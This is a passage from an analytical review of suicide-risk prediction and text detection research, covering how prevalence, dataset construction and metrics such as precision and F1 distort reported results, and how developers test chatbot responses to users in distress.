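The underlying studies are weak. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 to be at low risk of bias, and they left out another 48 because those did not report enough data.

### Why case-control studies look better

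Two studies in the review show how much precision depends on study design. Edgcomb and colleagues (2023) tested a classifier on 600 children seen in American emergency departments, of whom 47.3% were cases, and its precision was 90.3%. Cho and colleagues (2020) tested theirs on 111,843 people from the general population of South Korea, of whom about 0.1% died by suicide, and its precision was 0.3%.

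Edgcomb's classifier was better, with a likelihood ratio of 10.4 against Cho's 3.1, but that explains little of the gap in precision. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a likelihood ratio of 10.4 gives a precision of about 1%. Cho's classifier would have had a precision of about 74% if tested on a sample with 47.3% cases. In a case-control study, the researchers set the prevalence by choosing how many controls to include, so a precision calculated from that sample mostly reflects their choice.

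Spittal and colleagues corrected for this by applying the prevalence from cohort studies to the case-control results. That is why the two designs have nearly the same precision for self-harm in the table, 16% and 17%. Case-control studies still scored much higher on recall and ROC AUC. Neither measure depends on prevalence, so the correction doesn't change them and prevalence can't explain the difference.

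A likelier explanation is that many of the case-control studies involved an easier task. Cansel and colleagues (2023) compared people who had come to an emergency department after a suicide attempt with healthy people. Clinicians have to distinguish between patients who are all unwell, and many of those who will not attempt suicide share the diagnoses and histories of those who will. Some of the studies may not have involved forecasting, but the much easier task of finding events that a doctor had already recorded. The title of Edgcomb's paper describes its task as detecting children with suicide-related emergencies, and Fernandes and colleagues (2018) set out to identify suicidal thoughts and attempts in psychiatric records.

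### Shorter horizons and higher-risk groups

A forecast also needs a time limit, or horizon. Fewer people attempt suicide in a month than in a year, so a shorter horizon means a lower prevalence and usually a lower precision. Chen, Zhang-James and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death*, measured the effect on visits to psychiatric services by Swedes aged 18 to 39. They trained models on 433,024 visits and tested them on another 108,276, with these results:

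| Share of visits flagged | Recall, 90 days | Precision, 90 days | Recall, 30 days | Precision, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.0% | 74.2% | 12.8% | 44.9% |
| 1% | 17.5% | 64.6% | 21.1% | 37.3% |
| 5% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 52.9% | 18.7% |
| 20% | 77.4% | 14.3% | 80.7% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 94.0% | 7.0% | 95.2% | 3.4% |

When the model flagged 5% of visits, shortening the horizon from 90 days to 30 nearly halved precision, although recall rose slightly. Precision fell mainly because prevalence fell, from 3.7% of visits to 1.8%. The likelihood ratio hardly changed (about 14 and 13).

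These are some of the best results in the literature, and they show that precision can be well above a few percent. But they mostly concern attempts, since fewer than 100 of the 4,007 visits counted as positive at 90 days were followed by a death. Predictions are also scored per visit, so a patient who came ten times in the three months before an attempt could count as ten correct predictions.

Kitchen and colleagues found a similar effect of the prediction window in their Maryland data. As they widened it from seven days to a year, AUPRC and precision rose, while ROC AUC barely changed when they compared suicides with living patients. Only 16.7% of the people who died by suicide did so within a week of their last recorded contact with care, which left few deaths to predict in the one-week window. Their test samples were still easier than real screening would be, because about one person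 in 437 had died by suicide, compared with about one in 7,100 each year in the general population.

Clinicians often want short-term predictions, because patients leaving a psychiatric ward need help in the following days. Spittal and colleagues point out that 6.5% of these patients are treated for self-harm within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. A model with a likelihood ratio of 20, about double what the pooled models achieved, would have a precision of 58% over the year and 30% over the four weeks.

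Restricting prediction to high-risk groups raises the prevalence, but it can also make the model less accurate. A previous attempt or episode of self-harm was the most common risk factor in the models that Corke and colleagues pooled, appearing in 68 of the 102. It can't separate higher-risk from lower-risk people in a group where everyone has harmed themselves, and the models performed less well in those groups. Kitchen and colleagues found a similar drop among patients with a previous psychiatric hospitalisation. In insurance claims data, ROC AUC fell from 0.927 for everyone to 0.509 for these patients, hardly better than chance, although the group was small and the estimates varied widely.

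To get the figure of 66% for repeated self-harm, Spittal assumes a likelihood ratio of 10 in such a group, which may be too high. In the only cohort in their review made up entirely of people who had attempted suicide (3,790 people in Iran), the likelihood ratio for later suicide was 1.8.

### Does low precision make prediction useless?

Researchers who defend suicide prediction accept this arithmetic. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate that raising a patient's estimated risk from 1% to 10%, 25% or 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 11, 33 or 99. They consider it unreasonable to demand a precision of 50%, because ratios at the top of that range are rare anywhere in epidemiology. They argue that an estimated risk of 5% to 10%, when the average is 1%, can still be useful alongside a clinical assessment. It could prompt a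 clinician to make a safety plan with the patient or look for risk factors that treatment can change.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to judging models by precision, because precision depends on the threshold and the right threshold depends on what happens to the people above it. They would prefer models to give each patient a probability, as doctors already do for heart disease. Their example is OxSATS, a tool that Fazel helped to develop. It uses 11 facts about a patient who has come to hospital after self-harm to estimate the chance of suicide within a year. In patients not used to build it, OxSATS had a ROC AUC of 0.77, and its predicted risks agreed reasonably well with what happened.

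Their case relies heavily on cost. They cite an economic simulation by Ross and colleagues (2021), which asked how precise a model would need to be in American primary care for acting on its flags to be worth the money. At a specificity of 95%, the answers were:

| Intervention | Precision needed, attempts | Precision needed, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and telephone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
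| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

These thresholds are very low. The 0.1% precision that Spittal and colleagues calculated for suicide in the general population would be enough to justify the telephone calls, though not the therapy. The simulation depends on assumptions about how well the interventions work, but it shows that a model can be worth using even if it is wrong about 999 of every 1,000 people it flags. Chen and colleagues also suggest that low precision is tolerable if the response is harmless, such as more frequent follow-up.

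Critics reply that a harmless and effective intervention should go to everyone. Nielssen and colleagues argue that because most people rated high-risk will not die by suicide, whatever they receive must be benign. But if it is benign and it works, it is hard to justify withholding it from the other patients, who are still far more likely to die by suicide than the general public. Nielssen and colleagues describe a study of American soldiers discharged from psychiatric hospitals, in which the 5% rated at highest risk accounted for just over half of the suicides. An intervention limited to that group would therefore have missed nearly half of the soldiers who died by suicide. Spittal and colleagues make the same point about the cost simulation, and they worry that a low score could falsely reassure staff.

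The disagreement depends largely on whether the intervention is scarce. A hospital can plan to assess every patient who arrives after self-harm, and British guidelines recommend this. In that setting, a risk score adds little unless it changes what the patient is offered. A health system can't give a course of therapy to everyone who visits a family doctor, so it has to choose who gets it, and at present clinicians mostly choose by judgement. In Corke's meta-analysis, clinical judgement had the weakest pooled association with suicide of any method, although the difference was not significant.

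Neither side has evidence from a trial. As of 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had measured whether using a suicide prediction model changes patient outcomes. They mention an economic model in which a related tool, OxMIS, saved money and slightly improved health in England compared with usual care. Because the comparison was with usual care, it doesn't show that targeting some patients is better than offering the same help to all of them.

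Most existing models would not be ready for such a trial. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models, found that researchers had tested only 14 on new populations, and judged that five of those had performed well. Every study that developed a model was at high risk of bias. Developers had corrected 41 models for class imbalance, which inflates the predicted risks, but had adjusted the risks back to the real prevalence in only one of them. This seriously weakens the defenders' case, which depends on giving patients accurate probabilities. However, the critics' review draws on many of the same poor studies.

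### What carries over to reading texts

Detecting stated suicidal thoughts is easier than forecasting attempts or deaths, because the evidence is already in the text. Future attempts and deaths may depend on events nobody could foresee, such as a lost job or a friend's visit. Corke and colleagues raise the possibility that suicide is fundamentally unpredictable for this reason. If so, the likelihood ratio of about 10 may be close to the limit for forecasts, but there is no reason to expect the same limit for detectors.

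Some detectors have already exceeded it, at least on easy tests. The Verily filter described earlier had a likelihood ratio of about 127 on simulated messages. But on the harder set of messages about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's moderation model had a ratio of only about 9, similar to that of the pooled forecasts.

A false alarm also means something different for a forecast than for a text detector. If a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk of suicide, about 90 will survive and count as false positives, although the model made no mistake. Some may survive because they received good care. A detector that flags a post about a film, however, has misclassified the post. Precision is therefore a fairer measure of a text detector than of a forecast, provided the detector's makers claim only that it detects what the text expresses.

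Tests of text classifiers can have almost the same problems as case-control studies. A test set that combines posts from a suicide forum with posts about cooking has the same two faults as a study that compares patients with healthy people. Its makers chose the prevalence, and they left out the harmless posts that most resemble posts showing suicide risk.

Two further studies support the finding of McHugh and colleagues that few people who disclose suicidal thoughts die by suicide. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* reports that a structured screen for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, used in a psychiatric emergency department, had a precision of at most 1.2% for death by suicide at the cut-offs tested. The review *Suicide risk assessment* (2026) describes a study that asked more than 80,000 people about suicidal thoughts and followed them over four years. About 10 in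 3,000 of those who had such thoughts almost every day died by suicide, compared with 1 in 3,000 of those who had none. If a detector flagged exactly the people with near-daily suicidal thoughts, about 299 in 300 of its flags would still be wrong as predictions of death by suicide.

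## What studies of labelled posts report and what their scores hide

Researchers need labelled posts to test a suicide-risk detector. A random sample would contain hardly any posts that show suicide risk, so they look in places where such posts are common.

### How a collection gets its prevalence

The quickest way to label posts is by the forum they came from. The Reddit set in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* contains 116,032 posts from r/SuicideWatch, labelled suicidal, and 115,966 from r/teenagers, labelled harmless. The prevalence is 50% by design. After training on these posts, BERT, a small language model, found 96.7% of the suicidal ones and had an F1 of 97.4%.

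BERT probably gets part of that score by recognising which forum a post came from. Psychiatrists who read r/SuicideWatch posts for Aladağ and colleagues judged 25 of 175, or 14%, not suicidal. If the share is similar here, a detector that flagged only posts expressing suicidal thoughts would find about 86% of the "suicidal" class. BERT could reach 96.7% only by also flagging most of the remaining posts in that class, such as questions from worried friends. This test counts those flags as correct, but they would be false alarms in use.

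Other researchers use keywords to find likely posts, then read them. In *Detecting suicide risk among U.S. servicemembers and veterans*, Zuromski, Low and colleagues (2024) started with about 5.3 million public posts on RallyPoint, a social network for American military personnel and veterans. A program estimated how likely each post was to be relevant, partly from words such as "die", "hopeless" and "PTSD", and annotators read the most likely ones. Of the 7,967 posts they labelled, roughly one in eleven described the writer's own suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The share among all 5.3 million is unknown but almost certainly much lower.

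*Reading Between the Signs* (Blum, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) used posts from De Kindertelefoon, a Dutch support forum for 12- to 18-year-olds. Among posts that users had tagged with terms such as "suicidal thoughts", annotators found 569 that were risk-bearing and 138 that were not. The dataset also includes 1,300 random posts with neither those tags nor certain phrases about death, which lowered the share of risk-bearing posts to 28%.

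Their best detector had a recall of 91% and a precision of 92% on this mixture. The reported scores imply that it wrongly flagged roughly one in five of the 138 harmless posts with suicide tags, but only about one in a hundred of the random ones. Its overall false-positive rate of about 3% is an average of those two rates, weighted by the number of posts of each kind. With 1,300 harmless tagged posts and 138 random ones, the same detector would have had a much higher overall rate.

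Even data sets that researchers call imbalanced can have a much larger share of at-risk users than social media does. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Ensemble Model for Suicide Detection on Imbalanced Social Media Data*, note that people with suicidal thoughts are an extremely small share of social media users. Their own data set has 1,606 Weibo users whom psychologists identified from posts in a depression forum, and 2,915 other users, a prevalence of 36%.

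In competition data, posts that show risk can outnumber the rest. The suicide-risk challenge at the 2026 IEEE BigData Cup gave entrants 1,635 Reddit posts by 153 users. Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, whose system came third among 53 teams, describe the four risk levels in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026). The lowest, "indicator", covers the 611 posts that concern suicide but show no risk to the writer. The other 1,024 express suicidal thoughts (519), describe a plan or self-harm (391) or describe the writer's own suicide attempt (114). Every post concerns suicide, so the competition doesn't test how often a system would flag posts about homework or football.

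In *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media*, Yang, Leonard and colleagues (2025) applied the same four levels to 2,999 Reddit posts from r/SuicideWatch and other mental-health forums and rated 72% above the lowest.

| Collection | Main source of harmless items | Risk-bearing share |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, Yang and colleagues | Mental-health forums | 72% |
| 2026 competition posts | Posts that concern suicide without risk to the writer | 63% |
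| Reddit posts, *Two-Stage Voting* | r/teenagers | 50% |
| Weibo users, Li and colleagues | Random users | 36% |
| Dutch forum posts, Blum and colleagues | Random posts, plus some with suicide tags | 28% |
| RallyPoint test set, Zuromski and colleagues | Posts selected by keyword | 8.6% |

The lowest prevalence in the table is about 170 times the 0.05% used in earlier examples. None of these studies' precision figures would hold at 0.05%.

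### Labels and repeated authors

People who read the same post often disagree about what it expresses. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. On each, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zuromski's team reached 0.73, and the outside annotators they trained reached 0.65. Blum's two annotators reached 0.66 on 100 posts and settled their differences by discussion. One of them then labelled the rest alone. Yang's annotators, a faculty member and four undergraduates in computer science, reached 0.56.

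Some of the disagreement may come from the labelling rules. Yang and colleagues define an indicator post as one with "no explicit expression concerning suicide", but their example discusses why people die by suicide. The example fits Shelat and colleagues' definition better. Shelat and colleagues also found 163 pairs of nearly identical posts in the competition data, and about one pair in 15 had different risk levels. No detector that uses only the text could label both posts in such a pair correctly.

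Researchers can rarely check a label against what the writer later did, as *Suicidal Ideation Detection* (2019) notes in its review of earlier work. Labels from a live assessment can also be unreliable. Ma and colleagues used the answers that Lebanese helpline operators had recorded during calls. Of the 171 calls that matched more than one record, the researchers dropped 17 because the answers conflicted. They also counted a call as positive if the operator had marked any one of several questions "present", so a single mistaken mark could turn a negative call into a positive one.

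Labelling errors, like false alarms, matter more when risk is rare, because harmless posts far outnumber risk-bearing ones. Suppose annotators read an unfiltered sample in which 0.05% of posts were risk-bearing, and mistakenly marked 1% of the harmless posts as risk-bearing too. The wrong positive labels would outnumber the right ones by about 20 to 1. This is a good reason to enrich a collection before labelling it, even though enrichment makes precision harder to interpret.

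A model can also score well by recognising a person's style or circumstances if that person's posts are in both the training and test sets. Shelat and colleagues measured how much authors repeat themselves in the 24 risk and protective factors that the competition also asks for, such as hopelessness or a recent loss. If an author's other posts showed a factor, the odds that the next post would show it too were 6.2 times as high for the rarest factors, but only 1.1 times as high for the most common. Splitting an author's posts between the training and test sets therefore inflates scores most on the rare classes.

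Zuromski's team and Shelat's team kept all of a user's posts in either the training set or the test set. Ma and colleagues split their data by call, and because the helpline is anonymous, someone who called twice could be in both sets.

Keeping each author's posts together reduces the number of independent examples. One of Shelat's validation sets had 372 posts but only 32 authors, and the researchers consider its effective size closer to 32. They trained one system for the 24 factors three times, changing only the random seed, and its macro F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.61. Many published improvements are smaller than that 0.09 difference. Five of the 31 standard techniques they tested gave reliable gains. One of the five, giving rare classes more weight in training, raised macro F1 by only 0.008. Adding artificial posts did not help.

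### Explicit and implicit ideation

Collecting posts from suicide forums or by keyword search favours posts that mention suicide openly. Li and colleagues tested how much their Weibo detectors depended on such posts by deleting everything that the suicidal users had written in a depression forum. The average F1 of three standard models fell from 88.7% to 78.4%, and the F1 of the researchers' own system fell from 93.9% to 86.2%. The system missed one user who had expressed suicidal thoughts only in the forum. This user's remaining posts were mostly cheerful, so reading them more carefully would hardly have helped.

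*Two-Stage Voting* tests detection of implicit ideation on 1,605 posts that a language model wrote to suggest suicidal thoughts indirectly. BERT's recall fell from 96.7% on Reddit to 88.5% on this set. Length may explain some of the drop, because the artificial posts average 420 tokens (words or parts of words) and the study's BERT model read at most 256. Artificial posts can also have quirks that real ones lack. When Shelat's team generated posts for rare classes, 16.8% of them opened in a particular way that no real post did.

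This set of implicit posts is also poorly suited to measuring F1, because all 1,605 posts are risk-bearing. A detector can't raise a false alarm on it, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall. A program that flagged everything would score an F1 of 100%, slightly above the 99.7% the paper reports for its own system.

Results from the Lebanese helpline also suggest that indirect language is harder to classify. Ma and colleagues trained models to detect "at-risk" calls, in which the caller had a wish to be dead or general suicidal thoughts, and "high-risk" calls, in which the thoughts involved a method, an intent to act or a plan. The best models had a higher macro F1 on the high-risk task (81% against 79% in Arabic, 85% against 79% in English translation), although fewer calls were labelled high-risk. The researchers explain that callers state a plan directly, whereas milder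 suicidal thoughts sound much like general distress. However, several smaller models scored higher on the at-risk task, and the test sets had only 60 and 75 calls.

Zuromski and colleagues read all 16 risk-bearing posts their detector had missed and found most of them ambiguous. In one, the user wrote that they would never tell a doctor about having had suicidal thoughts, which might describe real thoughts or a hypothetical case. The detector's recall applies to posts like those the keyword search found. Posts about suicide that used other words were less likely to be in the test.

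### Language models as detectors

Since 2025, several teams have tested general language models as detectors, often "zero-shot", meaning the model gets instructions but no training on labelled posts. *Two-Stage Voting* tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, with three prompts. The model had to count any doubtful post as suicidal under the "bullish" prompt, be conservative under the "bearish" one, and weigh the risks like a professional under the "expert" one. The share of r/teenagers posts flagged can be calculated from the reported recall and F1 because the two classes were equal in size.

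| Detector | Recall, r/SuicideWatch | r/teenagers posts flagged | Recall, artificial implicit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, bullish | 99.98% | 82% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5, bearish | 89.9% | 15% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5, expert | 84.8% | 14% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, bullish | 99.7% | 54% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, bearish | 93.4% | 7% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, expert | 90.5% | 6% | 94.0% |
| BERT, trained on the Reddit posts | 96.7% | 2% | 88.5% |

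When a model answers only yes or no, the prompt acts as the threshold. The bullish prompt made GPT-5 flag four out of five posts from r/teenagers. On the artificial posts, the same prompt gave an F1 of 99.5%, the highest of any single model, because that set has no harmless posts to flag by mistake.

GPT-5's lower recall on r/SuicideWatch with the other two prompts is hard to interpret. Posts were labelled according to the forum they came from, so some that GPT-5 left unflagged may not have been suicidal. If 14% of the posts were mislabelled, a perfect reader's recall would also be about 85%.

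Smaller models did much worse without training. When Blum and colleagues prompted Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, its recall was at most 34% in English and 2% in Dutch, partly because the subject often triggered refusals. After training on labelled posts, its recall was 91%. Ma and colleagues saw a similar change in a 70-billion-parameter model built for Arabic. With zero-shot prompting, it found none of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set. After training, it found 12 and raised three false alarms.

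The 2026 competition tested models that entrants had already adapted to the task. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) describes training Qwen3.8-27B to check each post against a written definition of every risk level. Reading the answer from the model's internal state instead of its final word raised weighted F1 from 0.824 to 0.837. Recall for posts describing a suicide attempt rose from 67% to 74%, which corresponds to 49 and then 54 of 73 posts. A model can therefore have a weighted F1 of 0.84 and still put about a quarter of the most serious posts at the wrong level, because attempts make up only 7% of the posts and so have 7% of the weight.

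### Scores that hide a useless detector

The clearest example of a misleading weighted F1 comes from a study that used questionnaire data and no text. *Handling Extreme Class Imbalance* (Visweswaraiah, Banerjee and Romine, 2025) used 656 records from a long-running American study of adolescents, only four of them from participants who had attempted suicide. The models predicted an attempt from sex and scores for panic symptoms and suicidal ideation. The test set had 131 records, with one positive case.

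| Model | Found the one case? | False alarms among 130 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | No | 0 | 0.99 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 20 | 0.91 |
| Support vector machine | Yes | 31 | 0.86 |

The random forest had the highest weighted F1 of the three models even though it flagged nobody, so a reader who compared them by that score would choose it. The researchers do report its recall of zero in the abstract.

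The other two models' recall of 100% is hardly more informative, because finding one case out of one is compatible with a true recall from about 2.5% to 100%. The researchers also trained the models on artificial records, and the random forest then found the case but also flagged 85 of the other 130 people. A program that flagged 65% of people at random would have found the case about two times in three. A single positive test case is too little evidence for the paper's conclusion that artificial data can help with rare cases.

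Macro F1 can also make it hard to see that a detector is useless. One of Ma and colleagues' small helpline models labelled all 60 test calls negative on the high-risk task and had a macro F1 of 41%. On the at-risk task, two models labelled all 75 calls positive and scored 34%, while others that flagged nearly every caller scored between 34% and 37%. The researchers point out that macro F1 alone doesn't show whether a model flags no one or everyone.

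The two failures came from tasks with different prevalences, which partly explains why the scores are so close. If p is the prevalence, the macro F1 of each strategy is:

flagging nobody: (1 − p) / (2 − p)

flagging everybody: p / (1 + p)

In the at-risk task, where prevalence is 52%, flagging nobody gets a macro F1 of 32% and flagging everybody gets 34%. In the high-risk task, where prevalence is 30%, the scores are 41% and 23%. As prevalence approaches zero, they approach 50% and zero. Macro F1 therefore separates the two failures when risk is rare, but it gives the higher score to the detector that flags nobody.

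Recall separates them correctly, but a model that flags every caller also gets perfect recall. Ma and colleagues recommend reporting recall and AUPRC alongside macro F1. They also give the full counts for their main models, which are more useful than the summary scores. Their best model for detecting high-risk calls found 16 of 18 and wrongly flagged six of the other 42. Its precision of 73% may roughly hold in practice, because high risk is common among people who call a suicide helpline. The test set is small, though, so the 95% interval for recall runs from 67% to 97%.

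A scoring rule can similarly reward a system for returning nothing. The 2026 competition requires systems to quote the words that justify each risk level. If the annotators marked no words in a post, a system gets full marks for that post by quoting nothing. This is true of 588 of the 1,635 posts with public labels, so a system that never quoted anything would score 0.36 out of 1 on this part of the task.

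### Precision at lower prevalence

Blum and colleagues also built EARLY-SIB, a model that uses what a user of the Dutch forum has written so far to predict whether the user will later post about suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Of 7,540 users, 284 did so, a prevalence of just under 4%. Recall was 71% and precision 10%.

The model found about 200 of the 284 users and wrongly flagged about 1,800 others, so it flagged more than a quarter of all users. Flagging users at random would have had a precision of 4%, so the model does better than chance, but its positive likelihood ratio is only about 2.8. At a prevalence of 0.05%, it would raise about 700 false alarms for every correct flag.

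Even these figures depend on uncertain labels. The researchers used their own detector, rather than reading every user's posts, to decide who had written about suicide. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the forum's more than 37,000 posts, it would make at least 370 mistakes, so many of the 284 users in the positive class could be mislabelled. The researchers acknowledge that the detector misclassified some users, but do not estimate how many.

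The RallyPoint detector is much better, and Zuromski and colleagues report enough to work out how it would perform elsewhere. They give a recall of 85%, a specificity of 96% and a precision of 64%. Dividing the odds after a flag by the likelihood ratio gives the prior odds:

(0.64 / 0.36) ÷ (0.85 / 0.04) ≈ 0.084

That is a prevalence of about 8%. The paper's full counts give 8.6%, and the difference is due to rounding. The last column below applies the same error rates to a million posts with a prevalence of 0.05%.

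| | Test set | One million posts at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-bearing posts | 110 | 500 |
| Found | 94 | 427 |
| Missed | 16 | 73 |
| False alarms | 52 | about 44,500 |
| Precision | 64% | 1.0% |

On RallyPoint's 5.3 million posts, which span six and a half years, this would mean about 100 flags a day, one of them correct. The real prevalence on the site is unknown, so these figures are only an illustration.

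The estimate of 1% is probably too low, because the test contained unusually difficult harmless posts. The researchers read 16 of the 52 false alarms, and all 16 mentioned suicide or a risk factor such as depression. Most posts on a military network are about other things, and the detector would presumably flag few of them by mistake. If its false-positive rate on ordinary posts were 0.5% instead of 4.4%, precision at a prevalence of 0.05% would be about 8%, still far below 64%. Zuromski and colleagues say that the detector still needs to be tested on live posts.

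### Which measures researchers report

Reviews of this literature find that studies report different measures, which makes their results hard to compare. The review *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* found that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were the most common, and that only two studies also reported an AUC. In *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation*, Gil Arias, Blandón Andrade and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies with data sets ranging from about 500 items to more than 230,000. They decided against a meta-analysis partly because the studies' measures and definitions differed so much.

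García-Martínez and colleagues also found their 18 studies too varied to pool. They judged 13 to be at high risk of bias and the other five at unclear risk. The most common problems were in the analysis, including small or imbalanced samples, possible leakage between training and test data, and little checking of calibration. Half of the studies were also at high risk because of how they chose participants or data, mainly by using highly selected or enriched samples.

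Averaging accuracy across such studies can give a false picture of which task is easier, because accuracy depends on each study's prevalence. AUC does not depend on prevalence, so it is the fairer comparison. *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention*, a 2020 systematic review, reports practically the same mean AUC for models of suicidal ideation (0.78), suicide attempts (0.81) and deaths (0.79). The mean accuracies are 92%, 82% and 69%, which make ideation look much easier to detect. The two sets of averages may come from different studies, and the confidence intervals are wide.

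Most researchers in the field know that accuracy is misleading when classes are unequal in size, but they disagree about what to use instead. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (2024) recommends recall, precision, F1 and ROC AUC. *Efficient or Powerful?* (2025) warns that ROC AUC may be less informative when imbalance is severe, citing Davis and Goadrich. Zuromski and colleagues leave out accuracy because a detector that flagged nothing would have been close to 90% accurate on their data. They also say that imbalance biases ROC AUC, and they prefer the precision-recall curve.

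ROC AUC doesn't change with prevalence, so "biased" is the wrong word for it, but the RallyPoint results show why the researchers wanted another measure. Their detector had a ROC AUC of 0.98 and an AUPRC of 0.84, and more than a third of its flags were wrong.

### Recall first or precision first

Most of these researchers put recall first. Blum and colleagues call their application "life-critical" and argue that missing someone is far worse than checking a false alarm. Ma and colleagues make the same argument for helplines, where an unnecessary review may take a supervisor a few minutes but a missed high-risk caller could die. Zuromski and colleagues accept false alarms because their detector only triggers a suggestion to seek help, which a user who doesn't need it can scroll past.

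The argument for precision starts from the fact that people can act on only a limited number of flags. Shelat and colleagues recount that in 2019 the organisers of the CLPsych competition rejected a simple at-risk label because it picks out more people than anyone can respond to. They asked instead for graded levels of risk that would show whom to help first. In a later edition, systems also had to highlight the relevant text so that a reviewer could quickly see why a post had been flagged.

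False alarms can also harm the people flagged. Blum and colleagues mention stigma, anxiety and loss of privacy, and warn that moderators may not have time to respond to everyone their model flags. Zuromski and colleagues say they would want higher precision if a flag could lead to a welfare check or a stay in hospital.

Recall-first researchers are right that a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, but a rule that counted only misses would favour the helpline models that flagged every caller. Choosing a threshold also requires deciding how many false alarms one additional correct flag is worth, and the ratio a classifier achieves changes with prevalence. EARLY-SIB raises nine false alarms per correct flag on the Dutch forum, which a team of moderators might accept. The same team might refuse 700, even if it valued each life just as highly, because reading so many harmless posts would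 delay its response to the people who need help.

Ma and colleagues suggest giving helpline staff an estimate of the extra weekly reviews before they start using a model.

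## Developers' own tests of how assistants respond

Conversations about suicide are so rare that OpenAI does not rely on live data alone to learn how ChatGPT handles them. Before releasing a model, OpenAI and Anthropic also test it on conversations they have collected or written. They grade the model's replies, because a model can recognise that a user is suicidal and still reply badly.

### How a response test works

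To test a model, a developer assembles prompts, has the model answer them, grades each answer against written rules and reports the share that passes. In a single-turn test, the model answers one message with no conversation before it. In other tests, the developer gives the model a fixed conversation and grades only its next reply. In the most elaborate tests, a second language model plays the user and reacts to what the assistant writes, so the conversation can differ from run to run.

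For its single-turn tests, Anthropic writes some prompts that involve clear risk, such as a user in crisis asking about methods, some that are benign, such as questions about suicide prevention research, and some that are ambiguous, such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. OpenAI bases many of its test conversations on difficult examples from real ChatGPT traffic. A language model (an LLM judge) grades most of the answers, and clinicians rate a smaller sample.

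OpenAI's main score is the share of answers that do not violate its policies. It used to label this score "not_unsafe" and now calls it the safe completion rate.

### OpenAI's difficult conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to users in distress. OpenAI tested the new version and the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the August version. With that many conversations, the margin of error on each figure is less than three percentage points, so the difference is too large to be due to chance.

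The same update looks better or worse depending on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two other test sets, one about users' intent to harm themselves and one about requests for instructions. A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests.

| Test of the October 2025 update | Compared with | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Fall in failures |
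|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations | August GPT-5 | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Self-harm, intent | August GPT-5 | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | August GPT-5 | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| Clinicians' ratings | GPT-4o, an older model | not published | not published | 52% |

These failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, because a test that every model passes can't show which is better. These enriched test sets contain far more risk than real traffic does, and their risky conversations are harder than most. The update's 9% failure rate is therefore probably much higher than the rate among all ChatGPT users who mention suicide. The test could still miss kinds of failure that OpenAI had not yet noticed.

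Building a test from cases that earlier models failed also favours the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of a large pool of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If a developer builds a test only from the first model's failures, the first model will score 0% and the second about 95%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's self-harm set was much less extreme, since the August model passed 77% of it. But the company says it built its tests around cases that its existing models were not handling well, so some of the measured improvement may come from this selection.

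The clinicians' ratings are a useful check because they do not depend on an LLM judge. The clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI gives the sample size as 630. This appears to be the number of answers rated, because the three samples in its post add up to the "more than 1,800" answers it says clinicians reviewed. OpenAI does not report what share of each model's answers were undesired. A reduction of about 52% could be a fall from 50% to 24% or from 4% to 1.9%, which would leave very different numbers of users with a bad answer.

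Clinicians also disagreed about which answers were undesirable. Across the study's three mental-health areas, two experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time. How far that exceeds chance depends on how common undesirable answers were. If clinicians rejected half the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they rejected a fifth, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. Both ranges are below what most of the annotators of suicide-related posts achieved. A score of 91% therefore means that 91% of answers met OpenAI's rules, but a given clinician might reject some of those and accept some of the rest.

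### Conversations that change as the model answers

By 2026, OpenAI had added tests in which a simulated user tries to draw the model into bad answers over a long conversation. Among the self-harm tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), only these simulated conversations showed a clear decline in GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers received in August. The table compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant:

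| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard difficult conversations | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Prompts with images | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| Standards for users under 18 | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Simulated users | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. The share of violating messages rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, while results on the standard test hardly changed, so a company that ran only that test would have missed the increase.

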